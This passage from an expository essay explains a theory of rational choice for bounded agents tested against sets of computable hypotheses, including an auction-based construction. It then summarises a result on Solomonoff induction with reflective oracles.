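For example, suppose in each round she can take either a certain 0.3 or a ticket that pays 1 if a very distant binary digit of pi is 1. If nobody can predict these digits, the tickets pay 0.5 on average. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.8 falls short by an average of 0.3 per test, so she may keep rejecting it. One that promises 0.45 exceeds its promise by an average of 0.05, so she cannot reject it forever. Her estimates must eventually be at least 0.45, and by the first condition so must her rewards. She can achieve this only by taking the ticket most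 of the time. The same argument works for every promise below 0.5.

The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent. In one case, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent who knew all of logic would know which option she would choose, and would then prefer the other. The new theory avoids this contradiction because it doesn't depend on what an untaken option would have paid. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and estimates its payoff at 0.5 is always accurate, so in the long run she takes the first option almost every time.

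Oesterheld and colleagues prove, rather than assume, that a rational agent avoids Dutch books. If a fast program can always identify an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as the average guarantee. An agent who can decline a bookie's bets therefore does no worse, on average and in the limit, than if she always declined them. This reverses the order of explanation in logical induction, where freedom from exploitation comes first and the ability to learn follows from it.

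The theory still needs a limit, and it makes the choice explicit by defining its standard relative to a set of hypotheses. The set might contain everything computable in a given time or all programs that fit in eight megabytes. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to the hypotheses that a Bayesian is willing to consider. They say that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet on Goldbach's conjecture today. They do not show that their agents' estimates obey the laws of probability, and they leave open whether a stronger version of the standard would require this.

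Their most useful result on what an agent could have known is that, apart from trivial cases, a rational agent needs more computation time than the hypotheses that test it, but only slightly more. To build such an agent, they hold an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, directs the agent's choice and keeps the reward. A small allowance lets poor hypotheses bid again later. If each hypothesis takes about t² steps in round t, this agent can run in t² steps multiplied by any factor that grows without limit, however slowly, such as the logarithm of t. No agent that takes only about t² steps can meet the standard, except in trivial cases. The standard therefore requires little that the agent could not have worked out with the hypotheses' resources.

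### A class that contains its own best predictor

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum 2026) examines a way to close this gap completely. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by averaging the predictions of every hypothesis in a class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The average does almost as well as the best hypothesis in the class. But if the class contains every computable hypothesis, the average is not computable, so the predictor is more powerful than the hypotheses it competes with. An oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, does not help, because once the hypotheses can use it too, the best predictor again needs something stronger.

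A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and it may answer at random in borderline cases where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The best predictor then belongs to the class it competes with. It can learn whatever reasoners of its own kind could have learned, which no logical inductor can do.

A simple pattern shows the reflective predictor's advantage. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this pattern if someone uses its predictions to choose the odd bits, much as the troll used the mathematician's credences. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns the pattern however the odd bits are chosen. She also bounds the total error in terms of the length of the rule. If a description of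 the rule, plus a fixed constant, takes 100 bits, the expected number of predictions that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. These misses may all come early, as an inductor's losses may, but here the theory at least bounds their expected number.

The predictor needs a reflective oracle to do this. A computer can approach some reflective oracles in the limit, but it cannot calculate one. An agent that runs on a computer therefore cannot compete in this way with reasoners as powerful as itself, and has to accept a standard set by reasoners with slightly less computing time.
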